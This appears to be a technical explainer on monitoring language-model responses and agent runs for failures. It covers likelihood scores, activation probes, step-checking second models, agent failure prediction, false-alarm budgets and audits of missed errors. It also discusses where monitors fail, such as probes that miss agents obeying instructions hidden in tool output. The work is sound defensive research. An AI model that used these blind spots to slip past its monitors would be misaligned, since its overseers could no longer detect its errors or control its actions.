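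Gao also proves that activations give an ideal monitor no information beyond what it could compute from the same text. The model computes its activations from that text, so a monitor with a copy of the model and enough computing power could reproduce them. The same argument applies to token probabilities. Probes are still useful because real text monitors are far from ideal. But a document the model hasn't read, a failed test or an error message from a tool adds new information and can expose a wrong answer even when the model's probabilities and activations look the same as for a right one.

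### Why more likelihood scores add little

It's tempting to combine perplexity, token entropy and several other likelihood scores, since they all cost so little. They usually rise and fall together, however, because they all summarise the same probabilities. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of $A$, follow normal distributions with equal spread, and have a correlation of $\rho$ among both healthy and failed responses. The AUROC of their average is

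$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each score has an AUROC of 0.75 and their correlation is 0.95, averaging them raises AUROC to only 0.753. With a correlation of 0.2, the average would reach 0.808.

Published results fit this explanation. In the loop study by De Negri and colleagues, windowed entropy flagged 79% of the tokens inside Apertus's loops and windowed negative log-probability flagged 81%. In the warning window before the loops, both flagged about 2% of tokens. Effective rank and three other scores that Wang and colleagues computed from ten sampled answers also performed similarly, with average AUROCs within 0.008 of one another for each of three models.

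Two scores with similar AUROCs may miss different failures, so an engineer should count the overlap on validation data. Suppose two alarms each catch 28 of 40 uncertain errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 36. If both catch the same 26 errors, together they catch only 30.

### What a combination catches

An invented example shows what a different kind of signal can add. Of 100 failures, 40 are uncertain errors, 40 are confident errors and 20 are loops. A likelihood alarm catches 70% of the uncertain errors, 10% of the confident errors and no loops. A source check, which compares claims with trusted documents, catches 50% of the uncertain errors, 60% of the confident errors and no loops. A repetition rule catches 95% of the loops and nothing else.

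If the likelihood alarm and the source check miss errors independently, together they catch 40 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 34 uncertain errors and 40 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 25.6 confident errors.

| Failure | Number | Likelihood alarm | Source check | Repetition rule | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 40 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Confident errors | 40 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 25.6 |
| Loops | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
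| Total | 100 | 32 | 44 | 19 | 78.6 |

Detections rise from 32 to about 79, assuming the two checks are independent. They may not be. The likelihood alarm and the source check may both miss a single wrong digit, which would lower the total. But a model may be most uncertain about obscure subjects that the trusted documents don't cover, and then each check would catch errors the other misses. With the same individual detection rates, the total could be anywhere from 71 to 87.

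Adding likelihood signals to other kinds of signal has produced only small gains, both in Itkin's results and in those of Thoria and colleagues.

The 79 detections may include no early warnings. The repetition rule detects loops only after text has repeated, and the source check needs a finished claim to compare. The likelihood alarm may go off at the first wrong token, with no lead time. If the engineer adds an activation probe that warns of 60% of loops, close to the frozen probe's results on Apertus and Llama, 12 loops would come with an early warning. But the number of detected loops would rise only from 19 to 19.6, so the probe would look nearly useless to anyone comparing totals.

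### Sharing one false-alarm budget

Adding alarms can also raise the rate of false alarms. If three alarms each flag 2% of healthy responses, together they flag 6% if no response is flagged twice, 5.9% if their false alarms are independent, and 2% if all three flag the same responses.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 responses fail, in the proportions above. The likelihood alarm alone catches 160 failures and raises 190 false alarms, so 46% of its alarms are correct. If false alarms are independent, the combination catches 393 failures and raises about 559 false alarms, so 41% are correct. It catches 233 more failures but raises 369 more false alarms, which could be a good trade. However, some of the gain comes from allowing more false alarms, so it would be unfair to compare the combination with a single alarm set to a 2% false-alarm rate.

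The engineer should therefore set the threshold on the combined alarm. To put the three scores on a common scale, the engineer replaces each one with the share of healthy validation responses that reach at least that score at any point. The combined score is the smallest of the three shares, and an alarm goes off when it falls to a chosen limit. The highest limit that keeps alarms on healthy responses within the budget determines all three thresholds.

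With a 5% false-alarm budget, at most 50 of 1,000 healthy responses may set off an alarm. Three alarms that each flag 2% of the responses go off 60 times in total. If ten responses set off two alarms each, only 50 responses are affected and the thresholds can stay. If no response sets off more than one alarm, an equal split limits each alarm to about 16 responses. An equal split is simple but not necessarily best. For example, a repetition rule that still catches nearly all loops at a 0.5% false-alarm rate would leave more of the budget for the source check. Searching for the best split can overfit the validation data, so the final false-alarm rate needs to be measured on new responses.

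An agent gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm on the same task. If $p$ is the chance of a false alarm on each attempt or step, and the $n$ chances are independent, the rate for the whole task is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm over five independent checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. An engineer who wants to interrupt at most 5% of healthy tasks therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per task.

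### Checking each step with a second model

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a monitor that comes close to an outside check. A second model scores each new part of a response, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. One way to set that threshold is to choose the highest value that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

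where $n$ is the number of healthy validation responses, $\hat{R}$ is the share of them that raise an alarm, and $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm budget. With 200 responses and a 5% budget, this allows nine alarms, one fewer than a plain count would. In return, the false-alarm rate on new responses from the same source stays within the budget on average. A stricter version limits the chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds the budget.

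For mathematics, the second model was a process reward model, trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. It monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. In solutions with a wrong final answer, the alarm typically came about halfway through. More complex monitors based on sequential hypothesis tests caught more of the wrong solutions but raised the alarm much later. Nobody marked the first wrong step, so the results don't show how many alarms came before the mistake.

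Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the second model's score with a likelihood signal, the lowest token log-probability in each of Mistral's steps. With the false-alarm rate limited to about 30%, the process reward model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions and the likelihood signal caught about 50%. Scores that used the whole token distribution did about as well as the log-probability, which is more evidence that another likelihood score would not match the process reward model.

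The comparison covers one older model on one kind of problem, and false alarms on 30% of healthy responses would be too many for most systems. Running the second model at every step also takes much more computation than reading probabilities that already exist. Schirmer and colleagues suggested combining signals as future work but did not test the idea, so we don't know how many of the remaining errors the likelihood signal would have caught.

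The second model also has to suit the type of failure being monitored. A model trained to detect harmful text token by token caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset. Llama Guard, which was not trained specifically for this kind of monitoring, caught fewer than 80% in a set of conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. The datasets differ, so training may not explain the whole gap.

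### Combining text and activations

Gao tested whether text and activations work better together. The three tests with enough healthy examples to set a threshold were recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In each test, one monitor used the text, another used activations, and a third combined their predictions.

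| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detected, 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
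| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |

Combining text and activations helped most on high-stakes requests at the 5% budget, where it raised detection by 26 percentage points over text alone (95% interval, 15 to 43). At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points, and its interval included zero. The combination was no better than activations alone on refusals at the 5% budget, and no better than text alone on hidden instructions at either budget.

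Part of the difference may come from the text monitors. The monitor for high-stakes requests used only the words, while the other two also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, which left less for the activations to add. None of the monitors used the agent's own token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what a likelihood signal would contribute.

AUROC was a poor guide to detection at low false-alarm rates, as it was for loops. Another probe on the hidden-instructions test averaged activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. It caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at the 5% false-alarm budget, and only four at 10%. In a separate exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose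 from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach reduced detection at the 5% budget from 71.9% to 57.4%.

Gao also asks how many independent healthy examples an engineer needs to be confident in a threshold. Suppose the threshold equals the highest healthy validation score, the strictest choice the data allow. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most $\beta$, the number of examples $m$ must satisfy

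$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\beta)}$$

Gao's procedure needs at least 59 examples for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. A fourth test, on an agent that used a browser, had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Meeting the minimum does not indicate how many failures the monitor will catch.

Even enough examples can't protect against a change in the data. On hidden instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. For the activation monitor, Gao puts the probability of a rate this high at about 0.002 if the validation and test cases had come from the same source. (Each case in this test combined ten attempts at the same task.)

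### Predicting that an agent's run will fail

For agents, the record of steps may be more useful than the probabilities of individual words. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on logs from four benchmarks that include web tasks, customer service and command-line work. Each log was labeled as a success or failure, and nobody had to mark where a failed run went wrong.

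The monitor turns each step into a short record of the action, the tool, its result and other details. A trained component assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 event types. A small recurrent network then processes the events in order and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. If the horizon is unlimited, the monitor predicts whether the run will fail at all. The alarm threshold is set using successful runs, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

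The last column of the next table shows how much of a failed run remained at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Share of run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | No limit | 66% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
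| τ²-Bench | No limit | 88% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | No limit | 70% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | No limit | 88% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The longer horizon gives much more time to act but catches fewer failures on three of the benchmarks. The short horizon is little use on WebArena, where runs average nine steps and 3.5% of a run is about a third of a step.

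De Negri and colleagues point out that PrefixGuard measures time from the end of the run, so an alarm halfway through may come after the decisive mistake. The alarms may also partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the monitor could learn which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not test the monitor on new tasks or new agents.

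Two of the competing methods, DeepLog and LogBERT, work much like perplexity. They learn what successful runs look like and score a new run by the average negative log-probability of its logged actions, not of the agent's own tokens. With a three-step horizon on τ²-Bench, DeepLog had a PR-AUC of 0.303 and LogBERT 0.071, compared with 0.699 for PrefixGuard and 0.087 for chance. An unusual sequence of actions often isn't a failure, just as unusual text often isn't, and failed runs can also look familiar.

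*PrefixGuard* also includes a small test of combining a learned signal with a written rule. Huang and colleagues condensed the event histories into a simple diagram of states, each with an estimated risk of failure, then added a rule that the agent must read information between any two changes it makes. In one state with an average risk of 13.8%, the risk was 9.8% when the agent was free to make another change, 15.8% when it still had to read something, and 30.8% after it had broken the rule. Adding the rule raised PR-AUC from 0.457 to 0.510. The result comes from one benchmark, but it shows that a simple rule can add information to a trained monitor.

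### Predicting a harmful act before it happens

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests early warning more directly, because the monitor doesn't see the failure itself. It contains 1,000 sequences of actions, in matched ethical and unethical versions. Each unethical sequence stops before the first openly unethical act, and each step looks acceptable on its own. In one example, an admissions committee publishes its criteria, revises their weights and discusses which applicants suit which staff, all to favour people it has already chosen.

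Human judges had an average F1 of 0.907, which was raised by the researchers' removal of annotators who scored below 0.3. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 from a written instruction, and an activation probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774. Safety classifiers from the Qwen3Guard family scored 0.175 to 0.261. When half the cases are unethical, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667, so a score near 0.7 is only slightly better than flagging everything. The main comparison includes no likelihood signal.

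Because unethical acts are rare in practice, the researchers also asked how well the models would do if only 8% of sequences were unethical. A useful monitor would have to miss at most 25% of those sequences, and at least 70% of its alarms would have to be correct. None of the listed models met both requirements. All of GPT-5.4's alarms were correct, but it missed 31% of the unethical sequences. Gemma missed 14%, but only 35% of its alarms were correct.

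Combining the two models' verdicts would not solve the problem. An alarm that required both models to agree would miss at least the 31% of unethical sequences that GPT-5.4 misses. If either model could raise the alarm, Gemma's false alarms would remain, and at most 38% of alarms would be correct even if the pair caught every unethical sequence. A better combination would have to use graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, or add a signal that catches different cases.

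### Separating results by task and resetting thresholds

An overall false-alarm rate can hide a group of users who see far more alarms than others. In Gao's test on hidden instructions, the text monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% budget. Both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Every correct alarm also came from Slack, so the monitor gave no protection on the other kinds of task. These counts are too small to set a separate threshold for Slack, but they show where to collect more data. An engineer should report detections, false alarms and leads for each kind of task, along with the number of cases behind each figure.

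Thresholds also need to be reset when the system changes, because a new model, system prompt, tool or sampling setting can shift the scores of healthy responses. A new model also changes the activations, so a probe needs to be retrained or at least retested. The safest procedure is to run the new version on a fixed set of prompts, label the responses, and set new thresholds from the healthy ones before using the monitor again.

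Some monitors update their thresholds continuously, and their performance depends heavily on which data they use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. A monitor that updated its threshold only after successful runs flagged 94.1% of failures and 8.2% of successes, while one that updated after every run flagged 29.4% of failures and 0.5% of successes.

Suppose 30% of runs fail and every failed run scores higher than every successful one. A threshold that flags 10% of all runs catches only a third of the failures and never flags a successful run. A threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs catches every failure. But updating the threshold from successful runs alone requires reliable information about which runs succeeded, and it doesn't protect against every change. When several conditions changed at once in the robot study, the false-alarm rate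 rose to between 19% and 37%.

### Deciding what an alarm triggers

An alarm can stop the response, draw a new continuation, call a slower check or ask a person to review the case. To fit the false-alarm budget to the cost of the action, let $p$ be the share of responses that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor catches, $b$ the benefit of acting on a failure, and $c$ the cost of acting on a healthy response. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

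$$f^* = \frac{p\,d\,b}{(1-p)\,c}$$

With 5% failures and the invented combination's detection rate of 78.6%, the break-even false-alarm rate $f^*$ is 4.1% if a false alarm does as much harm as a correct one prevents. It rises to 20.7% if a false alarm does only a fifth as much harm. The combination's false-alarm rate of 5.9% would therefore be acceptable for redrawing a continuation with little compute, but too high for interrupting the user if a false interruption does as much harm as a correct one prevents.

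*RESCUE* (2026) found that a monitor for robot-control models caught 87.9% of failures but raised too many false alarms to be worth acting on. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had set the threshold for a nominal rate of 5%. Checking in stages can reduce how often false alarms interrupt the user. A likelihood alarm with a loose threshold could trigger a source check, and only a failed source check would interrupt the user. But this would miss confident errors that raise no likelihood alarm, so the source check also has to run on some responses that look safe, or on every response where an error would be serious.

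### Auditing responses that raised no alarm

Reviewing only flagged responses shows how many alarms were correct, but not how many failures the monitor missed. To estimate that number, an engineer has to review a random sample of unflagged responses.

Suppose a monitor flags 600 of 10,000 responses, and reviewers find 300 real failures among them. Reviewers then check a random 2% of the other 9,400 and find three failures in those 188 responses. Each sampled response represents 50, so the monitor probably missed about 150 failures, and its detection rate is 300 out of 450, or 67%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three failures. The monitor could plausibly have missed anywhere from 30 to 440, which would put its detection rate between about 41% and 91%. Even if the sample had contained no failures, the monitor could plausibly have missed up to about 150.

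The sample doesn't have to be uniform. It can include more responses from a new task, or from tasks where errors do the most harm, as long as every response has a known chance of selection. If $q_i$ is that chance for response $i$, the estimated number of missed failures is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \in \text{failures found}} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

If the audit samples a group of responses at 10%, each failure it finds there counts as 10, and if it samples a group at 1%, each failure counts as 100. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to adjust the thresholds of several verifiers when the system observes only some of the outcomes. The audit must also give the most confident responses a reasonable chance of selection, or it would rarely find the confident errors that a likelihood alarm misses.

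Reviewers also need a standard that is independent of the monitor and, where possible, of the usual success test. Huang and colleagues took 265 customer-service runs that their benchmark had counted as successes and checked them against five written rules, such as one requiring refunds to go to an allowed payment method. Twenty-one of the runs, or 7.9%, broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on the benchmark's results would have learned to treat those runs as successes.
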